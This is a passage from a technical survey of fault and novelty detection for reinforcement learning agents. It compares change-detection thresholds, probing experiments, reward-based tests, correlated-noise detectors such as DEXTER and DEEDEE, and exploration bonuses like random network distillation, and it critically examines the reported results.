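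Their solution uses two thresholds. While the evidence of a change is below the lower threshold, the agent follows the best policy for normal demand. Between the two, it chooses the orders that would reveal most about whether demand has changed, and above the upper threshold it switches to the best policy for the new demand. With room for 20 units and a penalty of 100 per lost sale, the average cost was 4,579, compared with 4,980 for a single threshold and 4,057 for an ideal agent that knew when demand would change. Across six settings, the second threshold removed 29% to 43% of the extra cost of not knowing when demand changed. The gain was largest where the normal policy was least informative. In the setting above, the normal policy gave 2.56 nats per step out of a possible 8.45.

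These results assume that the agent knows both demand patterns exactly and that the designer can tune both thresholds by simulation. Later papers refine parts of the scheme. *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (2022) derives a threshold that depends on the current state, and *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (2025) determines when to take a more informative measurement despite its higher cost.

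Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, consider an agent that has several possible probes and does not know which ones the change affects. If only one of eight probes would reveal the change, trying them in rotation takes about eight times as long as using the right one throughout. Their method learns which probe to use, with each probe's log-likelihood ratio as the reward. It restarts the learning at regular intervals, because otherwise it would settle on whichever probe looked best before the change. They prove that for long times between false alarms, the detection delay approaches $\ln\eta$ divided by the information from the best affected probe. In their setting a probe only produces a reading, whereas a lander's probe also moves the craft.

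### Deliberate probing

A pilot who suspects an engine fault might yaw the aircraft from side to side to see how it responds. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to motivate an agent that runs its own experiments. The agent trains in many environments where some properties, such as the mass of a block, vary and others, such as the health of the motors, stay fixed. It should accept a new mass but report a broken motor, even though either may make a block hard to lift.

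The agent proceeds in three steps:

1. It interacts with the new environment and picks out the training environments that seem most similar. If it fails to lift the block, these are the ones with heavy blocks.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose outcomes, across the new environment and the similar ones, split into two well-separated groups.
3. If the new environment ends up in a group of its own, the agent reports that a property which stayed fixed in training has changed.

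Sontakke and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-fingered robot and on three simulated walkers and runners, with ten random seeds for each combination of properties. With the three-fingered robot, it detected every change in sensing frequency and raised no false alarms. Small changes were harder to detect, and detection was poor when the body mass of two of the walking robots was 0.8 or 1.2 times normal. Changes in gravity were the hardest to identify. A baseline that compared learned dynamics models of the old and new environments was less accurate and raised many false alarms.

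Some of the learned experiments made physical sense. A robot used its body as a sail to test for wind, and did headstands to test its mass without depending on friction. But few operators would want a working robot to do headstands. The search also needs repeated trials in the new environment and continued access to the training environments. GalilAI is therefore better suited to a check before deployment than to monitoring during a flight.

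Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, use a fixed library of short test movements instead, each of which exercises one motor. They study *dormant* faults, in which a motor weakens but the current policy hardly uses it, so the trajectories look exactly as before. After each test movement, the method compares the response with two predictions, one for a healthy motor and one for a weak motor, and updates the probability that each motor is at fault. It then picks the next movement by how much it should reduce the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of faults detected on six simulated robots:

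| Robot | Random test movements | Best of six other methods | Nguyen and Huynh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Hopper | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Swimmer | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Walker2d | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |

Every method did well on robots with few motors, because even random tests soon reach the faulty motor. On Humanoid, the most complex body, every method missed most faults. The percentages come only from trials with a fault, so they don't measure how often each method would report a fault in a healthy robot. The method also assumes that at most one motor has weakened and needs labelled examples of faults to calibrate its predictions.

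An agent that is still learning needs probes for a similar reason. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) explains that a good learner soon stops trying poor actions, so it can miss a change that makes one of them worthwhile. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends the idea to sequential decisions. At regular intervals, the agent spends a whole episode acting at random. Separate tests check for changes in the average reward and in the probability of each next state, for every combination of state, action and time step. If any test detects a change, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again.

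Their proof that this is close to the best possible assumes that random actions reach every state reasonably often and that changes are far enough apart. They also calculate that MASTER, the main earlier method with similar aims, could not raise an alarm until after more than $10^{19}$ episodes. In tests on ten small benchmarks of 50,000 episodes each, DARLING earned more reward than every rival method when conditions changed abruptly, although almost all of the experiments violated the proof's assumptions.

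It is less clear how much of this advantage came from detection. In a problem with 25 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, their formula schedules one random episode in about 1,200 before the first restart, or about 40 over the whole run. Those 40 episodes contain 800 steps, too few to try most of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and step even once.

### Monitoring the rewards

A monitor could also watch the rewards instead of the dynamics. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) does this for a frozen policy. The method needs no model of what has changed and assumes only that the change lowers rewards. This is difficult because rewards within an episode depend on each other and vary much more at some steps than at others.

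Their test uses this structure to weight the rewards. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers each by 1. The plain total drops by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fault is hard to detect. Dividing each reward by its variance before adding gives a drop of 1.01 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the drop is five times larger relative to the standard deviation. For correlated rewards $X$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the score becomes $\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} X$, and the test raises an alarm when the score is unusually low. If rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers all of them equally, no test with the same false-positive rate detects the fault more often.

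Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by joining randomly chosen clean episodes into artificial records of 30 or 50 episodes and running the test on them. They choose the threshold that gives a false alarm in 5% of the records. Sampling whole episodes preserves the dependence between steps, and the actual false-alarm rates were close to 5%.

They compared the test with three standard ones, including CUSUM, on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. When they increased the penalty for strong control actions, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests mostly missed it. On Pendulum, a test of the average reward missed the change even when the penalty was three times its normal value.

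The weighting can also make the test miss a change. A longer pendulum, for example, lowers some rewards but slightly raises the steady ones, which get most of the weight, so the basic version of the test fails. Running it alongside two standard tests fixed this but made detection slightly less sensitive.

A deployed agent often has no reward to monitor. A computer could calculate the lander's reward from its sensor readings in flight, but a broken tilt sensor would corrupt the reward too. For a robot arm, the reward may depend on the true position of an object, which only the simulator knows. Greenberg and Mannor say their test works on any signal that repeats by episode, so a designer could use the prediction errors of a dynamics model instead. Aljaafari and colleagues apply CUSUM to the scores of their own detector, and Nasvytis and colleagues do the same in a version of theirs called DEXTER+C.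 In a 2026 comparison, however, CUSUM-type detectors were slow to detect changes.

Even when available, rewards are usually a weaker signal than transitions. Banerjee and colleagues recommend using them only when the reward function changes and the dynamics stay the same. Reward tests also won't detect a change that the policy handles well, which is an advantage if the operator cares only about performance. Their slower response is a bigger problem. When Greenberg and Mannor raised HalfCheetah's control cost by 10%, the test needed its longer window of 50 episodes to detect the change. That may be fast enough for gradual wear in a factory robot, but not for a lander, which has only one descent.

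## Disturbances that are correlated in time

The tests in the last section add up evidence from each step, so they accumulate little evidence of a fault that leaves every step looking normal. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that many real faults are close to this, and give the example of a smudged camera lens. Suppose a smudge shifts each position reading by 1 cm, and ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. No single reading looks odd. A filter that averages 25 readings cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2 cm, but the 1 cm shift remains.

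### Changing the correlation and nothing else

To imitate such errors, they use an *autoregressive* process, in which each noise value depends on earlier ones:

$$Y_t = \mu + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \phi_k\, Y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random shock, $\mu$ is a constant, and the coefficient $\phi_k$ sets how much of the value $k$ steps back carries over. If every $\phi$ is zero, the noise is uncorrelated. If only $\phi_1$ is non-zero, each value resembles the previous one (*1-step* noise), and if only $\phi_2$ is non-zero, it resembles the one two steps back (*2-step* noise). Their illustration uses a coefficient of 0.95.

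Correlated noise is larger than independent noise unless the shocks are scaled down, because each value keeps most of the previous one and adds a new shock. Its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)/(1-\phi^2)$, where $\phi$ is the fraction of the previous value that is kept, so $\phi = 0.95$ makes the standard deviation 3.2 times that of the shocks. Multiplying the shocks by $\sqrt{1-0.95^2} = 0.312$ cancels this increase. The rows below use the same eight random shocks, and in the long run all three kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1.

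| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.30 | −1.10 | 0.80 | 1.40 | −0.50 | −0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1-step | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 2-step | −0.57 | 0.51 | −0.29 | 0.92 | −0.43 | 0.60 | −0.23 | 0.63 |

Every value is ordinary for noise of this size, but the 1-step values average 0.83, compared with 0.10 for the uncorrelated values, and the 2-step values alternate between negative and positive.

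Experiments that do not control the size of the noise are hard to interpret. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training agents from scratch under 1-step noise. With a coefficient of 0.9, the final reward of one HalfCheetah agent fell from 8,920 to −42. The paper notes that a larger coefficient makes the noise stronger as well as more correlated, so correlation may account for only part of the drop.

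### Three families of tests

Nasvytis and colleagues built three kinds of test from this noise:

- **ARTS** (Autoregressive Time Series) has a constant state, and the agent's only reading is the noise itself.
- **ARNO** (Autoregressive Noised Observation) adds a separate noise series to each reading and leaves the physics alone, which makes it a sensory anomaly.
- **ARNS** (Autoregressive Noised State) adds the noise to the state itself before each transition, which makes it a dynamics anomaly.

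In ARNO and ARNS, the policy trains under uncorrelated noise until its reward is stable. "Light", "medium" and "strong" noise reduce its reward by about 1%, 25% and 50% from what it could earn without noise. At a random step of a test episode, the noise becomes correlated and stays so until the episode ends. Because noise is present from the start, a detector can't succeed just by detecting that noise has appeared.

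They ran ARNO on Cartpole, Acrobot and the robot-arm task Reacher. They left Acrobot out of ARNS because noise on its state tended to raise the agent's reward, which made the three levels meaningless.

### Why the prediction error barely moves

ARTS shows the problem in its simplest form. Under uncorrelated noise, the current reading carries no information about the next, so a dynamics model does best by always predicting the average. It makes the same prediction after the switch to correlated noise. The readings have the same spread as before, so the errors do too, and a detector that scores each error separately should reach an AUROC of 0.5. PEDM, the dynamics-model detector described earlier, scored 0.51 on 1-step noise and 0.50 on 2-step noise. These scores also suggest that the size of the noise stayed constant, since noise 3.2 times larger would have produced larger errors and a much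 better score.

A model can also predict the next reading from the last one. The noise then adds an error of $Y_{t+1} - Y_t$, whose standard deviation is 1.41 for uncorrelated noise but only 0.32 for 1-step noise with a coefficient of 0.95. The fault makes the world look *more* predictable, so a detector that flags large errors will miss it.

On ARNO, PEDM averaged 0.59, and most of the gap above 0.5 came from Reacher with 1-step noise, where it averaged 0.84. With 2-step noise in Reacher it averaged 0.50, as one would expect, because 2-step noise leaves neighbouring readings uncorrelated. The 1-step result is harder to explain. PEDM's errors apparently rose, since a version that raises an alarm only when scores are high did so after about 20 steps. The 0.84 alone doesn't show this, because Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus it, so a drop in the errors would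 also count as a detection.

### How DEXTER works

Their own detector, DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), makes no predictions. It describes the recent shape of each reading and asks how unusual that shape is:

1. Cut the clean episodes into windows of ten steps, and treat each reading (each *dimension* of the state) as its own series.
2. Compute a long list of statistics for each series in each window, such as its minimum, median, number of peaks, frequency spectrum and correlation with its own past. The software package tsfresh supplies 794 of them.
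3. Fit an *isolation forest* to the statistics of each dimension.
4. During a new episode, compute the same statistics for the last ten steps, score each dimension with its forest, and average the scores.

An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees. Each tree splits the windows in two at a random cut-off on one statistic, then repeats this on each group until every window is alone. Suppose five windows have the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0 for some statistic. A first cut-off drawn at random between 1 and 5 isolates the window at 5.0 more than 90% of the time, while the window at 1.1 always needs at least two cuts. The forest therefore scores windows that take fewer cuts to isolate as more unusual.

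DEXTER+C adds a cumulative sum to these scores. With $A_t$ as DEXTER's score and $\bar A$ as its average on held-out clean data, it computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues calibrate on the highest sum in each clean episode and choose the level that only 1% of episodes exceed.

The paper describes this rule as information-theoretically optimal, but CUSUM's optimality results are for log-likelihood ratios, which are negative on average before the change. Here the increments average zero in normal conditions, so the sum wanders like a random walk, and longer episodes need a higher threshold. Also, in the procedure as printed, the sum used for calibration can go below zero, while the sum used for detection resets at zero and so tends to climb higher. If the sum behaves like a random walk, the true false-alarm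 rate would be nearer 2% of clean episodes than 1%.

### DEXTER against PEDM

The table gives averages over the noise levels and both kinds of correlation. "+C" marks the delay with a cumulative sum. Nasvytis and colleagues also added the cumulative sum to PEDM. They counted a missed anomaly as a delay of the full episode, about 200 steps.

| Test | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Delay, PEDM+C | Delay, DEXTER+C |
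|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.51 | 0.86 | 200 | 24 |
| ARNO, Cartpole | 0.57 | 0.88 | 146 | 17 |
| ARNO, Acrobot | 0.53 | 0.88 | 165 | 20 |
| ARNO, Reacher | 0.67 | 0.73 | 109 | 79 |
| ARNS, Cartpole | 0.62 | 0.79 | 58 | 26 |
| ARNS, Reacher | 0.52 | 0.60 | 197 | 136 |

DEXTER scored 0.89 on 1-step and 0.83 on 2-step noise in ARTS. Compared with PEDM and two statistical changepoint detectors, it was the best detector in 17 of the 18 ARNO settings and 11 of the 12 ARNS settings. The changepoint detectors look for a change in the average, and in Reacher they nearly always raised an alarm within the first few steps of an episode.

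The ARTS result is the most convincing, because the statistical properties of pure noise do not change over an episode. The other tests compare early steps with late ones, so drift may have affected their scores. On Reacher's ARNS test, DEXTER+C almost never detected 1-step noise, with average delays of 194 to 199 steps.

### Two features in place of 794

All 794 statistics are functions of the same ten numbers, so most of them must be largely redundant. Aljaafari and colleagues took this to its conclusion in a detector called DEEDEE, which keeps DEXTER's windows and forests but only two statistics. One is the window's mean. The other is a similarity between the last reading $x_{10}$ and the nine before it:

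$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^{9} (x_{10} - x_i)^2,$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings that the designer chooses. The similarity is high when the last reading is close to the others.

Neither statistic measures correlation in time, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why the pair detects it. Some arithmetic suggests that correlated noise changes the level and spread of a short window, which a detector can pick up. For pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten uncorrelated values has a standard deviation of 0.32. With 1-step noise and a coefficient of 0.95, that standard deviation rises to 0.92, so extreme window means become common. The average $d$ falls from 18 to about 4, because the last reading resembles its neighbours. With 2-step noise the changes are smaller: the standard deviation of the mean rises to 0.68 and the average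 $d$ falls to 11.

Using both statistics works better than using either alone. Averaged over 12 ARNO settings on Cartpole and Reacher, the AUROC was 0.78 with the mean alone, 0.82 with the similarity alone and 0.86 with both.

In the same settings DEXTER averaged 0.81, about 5 points below DEEDEE. On ARNS, DEEDEE's gain was about 9 points (0.79 against 0.70). Nearly all of that gain came from Reacher, where DEXTER was weak, and on Cartpole the two were within 2 points of each other. DEXTER's scores are identical to those Nasvytis and colleagues published, so it may not have been rerun on the same episodes. DEEDEE beat PEDM in 11 of the 12 ARNO settings, not all 12 as claimed. The exception was strong 1-step noise in Reacher, where PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. On an older set of disturbances, such as pushes and altered body mass, DEEDEE averaged 0.76 and DEXTER 0.79.

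DEEDEE also needs tuning that DEXTER does not. Aljaafari and colleagues chose $\sigma$ on 100 validation episodes. They describe a procedure that puts an anomaly into every training and test episode. If the same procedure generated the validation episodes, they tuned $\sigma$ on the kind of anomaly DEEDEE is supposed to discover.

The abstract claims a roughly 600-fold reduction in compute, counted in arithmetic operations or running time, but the paper supports this only with training times. It reports neither operation counts nor time per step in use. Fitting DEEDEE to 45 episodes of 100 steps in Pusher took about 2.2 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER (about 550 times as long) and four minutes for PEDM (about 110 times as long).

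Time per step matters more for a monitor, and DEXTER is slow at each step. In their later comparison, Mittag and colleagues found that extracting its features took about 4 milliseconds per step for the lander's eight readings and 117 milliseconds for a version of Breakout with 128. The lander has 20 milliseconds between steps, so DEXTER would just about keep up there, but a robot with a hundred readings would need a faster method. DEEDEE avoids this delay, so it probably saves a lot of time in use as well.

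### Large disturbances reverse the ranking

Nasvytis and colleagues also ran both detectors on older tests from the work that introduced PEDM. These tests scale, randomise or offset the agent's actions, change its body mass, or push it with a constant force, each at a minor and a severe level. On the severe Cartpole disturbances, PEDM+C raised an alarm after 1.1 to 2.9 steps on average. DEXTER+C took 50 to 69 steps on four of the five and never detected the constant push. PEDM also had the higher AUROC, at 0.90 to 1.00 compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER.

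They attribute this to DEXTER's need for a window of data. A severe push probably topples the pole within a few steps, ending the episode while most of the ten-step window is still clean. The averages of 50 or more may therefore mix quick alarms with misses, each counted as a full episode. For example, if DEXTER raised an alarm after 12 steps in four out of five episodes and missed the rest, the average would be about 50.

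PEDM did not detect disturbances as quickly on Reacher. Its AUROC was at least 0.95 on four of the five severe disturbances, but on three of those four, PEDM+C had a detection delay of more than 190 steps, which means that its cumulative sum seldom reached the threshold.

For minor disturbances, DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of ten settings, but its results were oddly uniform. Across all ten, its AUROC lay between 0.71 and 0.76 and its average delay with the cumulative sum between 42 and 54 steps, although the settings cover two very different tasks and five kinds of disturbance. If DEXTER were responding to the disturbances, its results should vary more than that. One possible cause is that its scores drift in every episode, disturbed or not, and a matched-time comparison would test this.

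Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running the two kinds of detector together. This is a good idea because they fail on different faults, and the increase in false alarms is limited. If each detector raises a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes, at most 2% of clean episodes will have a false alarm when both are running.

### What the window leaves out

A correlation estimated from a ten-step window has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so a coefficient of 0.95 is easy to distinguish from zero but one of 0.3 is not. A longer window would detect weaker correlation but would take longer to fill with faulty readings. Nasvytis and colleagues propose using windows of several lengths, which would detect weak correlation and still respond quickly to strong correlation, but would need more computation and create more chances of a false alarm.

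Both detectors also score each dimension separately. If someone reconnects the lander's tilt sensor backwards, the tilt series still looks normal, because the lander leans to both sides in ordinary flight. The fault shows only in the relation between tilt and rotation, where the tilt reading now moves left as the lander rotates right. A dynamics model would detect this at once. Aljaafari and colleagues also warn that averaging the scores can hide a change in a single reading. If one reading's score rises by 0.25, the average rises by 0.03 over eight readings and by less than 0.006 over the 45 readings of the Humanoid task.

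The two detectors also do not use the agent's actions. When Mittag and colleagues delayed the lander's recorded readings, DEXTER scored 0.508, no better than guessing, because a delayed series has the same shape as an undelayed one.

### Would a real fault look like this?

The tests change only the correlation of noise that was already present, which is a fair way to isolate the ability to detect correlation. But a disturbance such as a new smudge on a clean lens would add an error where there was none, and a one-step detector might catch the moment when it appears. The tests leave out that moment, so they make PEDM look worse than it might be in practice. They also start from an unusual normal state, in which uncorrelated noise has already reduced the policy's reward by up to half.

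Autoregressive noise is also a loose model of a smudge. With a coefficient of 0.95, an error halves in about 14 steps, which is just over a quarter of a second for the lander. This is more like vibration or gusty interference than dirt, which stays on the lens until someone cleans it. The 2-step version is even harder to match to a physical cause, although two sensors read in turn might produce something like it.

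The larger difficulty may be that correlated errors are common in healthy equipment. *ARTA* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in several time series at once, notes that drift often comes from ageing sensors, calibration errors and slow changes in the surroundings. In its experiments, correlated noise degraded most detectors far more than isolated spikes did, even with a coefficient of only 0.5. A robot whose sensors drift a little every day would give DEXTER correlated noise from the start. If the clean episodes include that drift, the detector will accept it as normal and may miss a smudge that behaves similarly. If they were recorded just after calibration, the detector will raise false alarms as the sensors age.

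## Exploration bonuses used as novelty detectors

Most of the detectors described so far need a model fitted after training, purely for monitoring. Some agents already have a measure of unfamiliarity from training. In a game where the first reward comes after hundreds of correct moves, an agent that acts at random may never find it. Designers of such agents often add an *exploration bonus* $i_t$ to the task's own reward $e_t$, so that the agent learns from $r_t = e_t + i_t$. The lander needs no such bonus, because its reward changes at every step and soon guides it in the right direction. Exploration bonuses are large in unfamiliar states and small in familiar ones, as an anomaly score should be. Müller and colleagues therefore suggested studying whether these bonuses could reveal anomalies after training.

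### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on $n(s)$, the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) mentions $1/n(s)$ and $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ as choices from earlier work.

Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 episodes on a grid of nine cells. It wanders at first, then settles on a route along the bottom row and up the right-hand column. Its visits over the whole of training are:

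| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 25 | 0 | 900 (goal) |
| Middle | 100 | 4 | 900 |
| Bottom | 1,600 (start) | 1,225 | 1,024 |

The bonus $1/\sqrt{n}$ is $1/\sqrt{1600} = 0.025$ for the start cell, 0.2 for the top-left cell and 0.5 for the centre. It is undefined for the cell with no visits, so a detector can use $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ instead. That gives the unvisited cell a score of 1 and changes the others only slightly.

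Counting works only if states repeat, and the lander's readings practically never do. *Pseudo-counts*, which Burda and colleagues credit to Bellemare and colleagues, get round this with a density model, which estimates how probable each state is. If a state has occurred $n$ times in $N$ steps, its estimated probability is $\rho = n/N$, and one more visit raises it to $\rho' = (n+1)/(N+1)$. Solving these two equations for $n$ gives

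$$\hat n = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If observing a state once more raises its estimated probability from 0.010 to 0.012, the pseudo-count is about 5. A state the agent has never visited can have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles states the agent has visited.

### Copying a random network

*Random network distillation*, or RND, does without a density model. It uses two networks. The *target* network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The *predictor* network $\hat f$ trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The score is the copying error,

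$$\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2.$$

The predictor is trained to match the target's arbitrary outputs only on states the agent reaches, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar state.

Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation (RND) on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new pictures of it. They also plotted the prediction error through an episode of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The error jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, and it jumped most when the agent first handled a torch. The smaller jumps came at events that the agent had met several times before, so a sensitive RND alarm would also go off at rare but familiar events.

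*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) connects the RND score to epistemic uncertainty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks of the same design, the expected error is proportional to the variance among an ensemble of networks trained on the same data. An RND predictor with $K$ outputs matches an ensemble of $K+1$ networks. The match is only approximate for real, finite networks. If it holds, RND on states misses changes in dynamics, as ensemble disagreement does.

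### Curiosity about what happens next

A *curiosity* bonus rewards the agent for transitions that a learned dynamics model predicts badly or, in another version, for transitions on which several models disagree. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied et al., 2022) uses the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which has two networks. The first learns to infer the action taken between two successive observations, which pushes its features towards things the agent can affect. The second predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its prediction error is the bonus.

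Exploration bonuses based on prediction error use the same quantities as dynamics-model detectors, but large errors have different causes during training and after deployment. During training, the world usually stays the same while the model improves, so a large error mostly reflects a lack of experience. After deployment the model is fixed, so a large error may instead reflect a change in the world.

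### From a bonus that fades to an alarm

An exploration bonus is designed to disappear as the agent learns, so it would fail as an alarm if learning continued after deployment. Suppose a fault pushes the grid agent into the never-visited cell and holds it there, and the threshold is 0.3. If the counts keep rising, the score falls from 1 to 0.30 after ten more visits and then drops below the threshold, although the agent is still stuck. The designer must therefore freeze the counts or the predictor before deployment. RND also rescales each reading by a running mean and standard deviation, which must be frozen too, or they would gradually adapt to a permanent sensor offset and hide it.

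The designer must also choose between the two reference sets described earlier, the full training history and thirty clean episodes of the final policy. With $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, they give these scores:

| Cell | Score from the training history | Score from the final policy's episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Right column, middle row (on the route) | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Top left (25 visits, all early) | 0.20 | 1 |
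| Centre (4 visits, all early) | 0.45 | 1 |
| Top middle (never visited) | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the first detector classifies the top-left cell as familiar, while the second flags it as novel, giving it the same score as a cell the agent has never seen. Flagging the cell is safer if the policy has forgotten it, but raises a needless alarm if it has not. The predictor left over from RND training probably matches neither column, since it trained on each batch as it arrived and may have partly forgotten the early ones.

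The threshold can also cancel the effect of this choice. No cell on the route has a training-history score above about 0.03, so a threshold set just above the highest score in clean episodes would still flag the top-left cell.

*ANCHOR* (2026) shows how much the reference data matter. It studies agents that first learn from recorded data and then continue learning online. Its monitor fits five RND predictors to the recorded states, freezes them, and counts a state as highly novel if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on up to 10,000 recorded states, so about 5% of recorded states exceed the threshold. In a simulated kitchen task, the share of highly novel states during early online learning was 44% for a method that kept the agent close to a frozen copy of its starting policy, and 77% for another method. In a door-opening task it was about 95% for every method, which shows an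 operator only that the recordings do not cover what the agent now does.

A threshold that moves with recent scores would keep flagging states even when nothing was wrong. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) flags RND scores more than 1.28 standard deviations above average, which is roughly the most novel tenth of states. This makes sense for deciding where to explore, but an alarm with the same threshold would go off on about a tenth of steps in normal operation.

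### The noisy television

An agent that earns a bonus for prediction error can get stuck watching a television that shows random static, because no model can predict the next picture. Burda and colleagues observed something similar in Montezuma's Revenge, where the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. An agent with a prediction-error bonus moved back and forth between the rooms and averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation (RND).

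Counts can fail in the same way. Suppose a television in the middle cell of the grid's right-hand column shows one of 10,000 random pictures on each visit, and each picture is treated as a separate state. After 900 visits, the chance that the next picture is new is $(1-1/10{,}000)^{900}$, or about 91%. The cell therefore looks unfamiliar on nearly every visit, even though the agent passes through it in every successful episode. A low threshold would cause constant false alarms there, while one high enough to prevent them could hide real novelty everywhere else.

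Random network distillation (RND) removes one source of persistent prediction error, since its target network always gives the same output for the same input. It does not help when the input itself is random, because each new frame of static is an input the predictor has not been trained on.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains another network to predict the error that will remain once the dynamics model has learned all it can, and subtracts this prediction from the current error. In a grid world with both learnable and unpredictable cells, the resulting bonus produced a more accurate dynamics model than raw prediction error, visit counts or RND did. A detector could make the same subtraction. In the earlier touchdown example, the normal error was 9 at touchdown and 1 while coasting, and a fault raised the coasting error to 3. Subtracting the normal error leaves 0 for a normal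 touchdown, whenever it occurs, and 2 for the fault. In an unfamiliar state, though, the network's estimate of the normal error would be unreliable too.

### Does RND separate familiar from unfamiliar?

The main dispute about RND comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recordings. Such an agent may overestimate the value of actions that the recordings never show, and it cannot try them to find out. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, reverse the usual bonus and subtract it from the estimated value of the next action:

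$$Q(s',a') - b(s',a').$$

"Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration" subtracts an exploration bonus from the reward to keep the agent close to its recorded data. This works only if the bonus is low for recorded pairs of states and actions and high for others. Random network distillation (RND) performed poorly as the bonus in the paper's experiments, and the paper concludes that it was "not discriminative enough". It suggests that random networks may give useful features for images but not for the readings from the joints and continuous commands of simulated robots. The paper uses the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder instead.

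*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with recordings of a simulated walking robot. It compared scores for the recorded actions with scores for random actions and for recorded actions with varying amounts of noise added. RND distinguished the recorded actions from the others about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. In the code from the earlier work, Nikulin and colleagues found that the predictor had two fewer layers than the target. A predictor that is too small cannot copy the target even on familiar data, so its error is high everywhere. But the 2021 paper did not list its exact RND settings, so they could not confirm that this explained the earlier result.

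Training an agent with this version of RND still gave poor results. The score identified unfamiliar actions, but the agent could not follow its gradient back to familiar ones. Changing how the target network combined states and actions fixed this. A detector only has to tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones, so it does not need a gradient that an agent can follow. This suggests that RND's failure in 2021 is a weak argument against using it as an alarm. The evidence in its favour is also limited, because the test compared plots of scores on recorded states with altered actions and did not involve faults in a running agent.

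A predictor can also match the target on unfamiliar inputs, which then get low novelty scores. Nikulin and colleagues kept their predictor the same size as the target because a larger one sometimes did this. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, show the same failure with training points arranged in a ring. The score is high in some places outside the ring, but in the empty middle it is about as low as on the ring itself. A robot that has only walked around a table could likewise get a low score for a position in the middle of it. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) finds that RND also barely detects small changes.

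Jeong and colleagues trace the failure to the target and the predictor together. A random network tends to vary smoothly, in ways that a similar network finds easy to extend into gaps. They replace the target with cosines of random frequency, and a length scale $\alpha$ sets how quickly its output changes from one input to another. With a smaller $\alpha$, the predictor finds it harder to guess the target's output in a gap. Too small an $\alpha$ makes noise look new, however. Suppose the agent observes the same underlying state twice, and $q$ of its inputs are pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average correlation between the two target outputs is

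$$\left(1+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-q/2}.$$

With ten noisy inputs, the correlation is 0.55 when $\alpha$ is four times $\sigma$, but 0.004 when they are equal. When they are equal, the predictor has to learn each observation almost from scratch, so the noisy-television problem returns. Jeong and colleagues suggest using separate length scales for noisy and meaningful inputs, which requires knowing which inputs are noisy.

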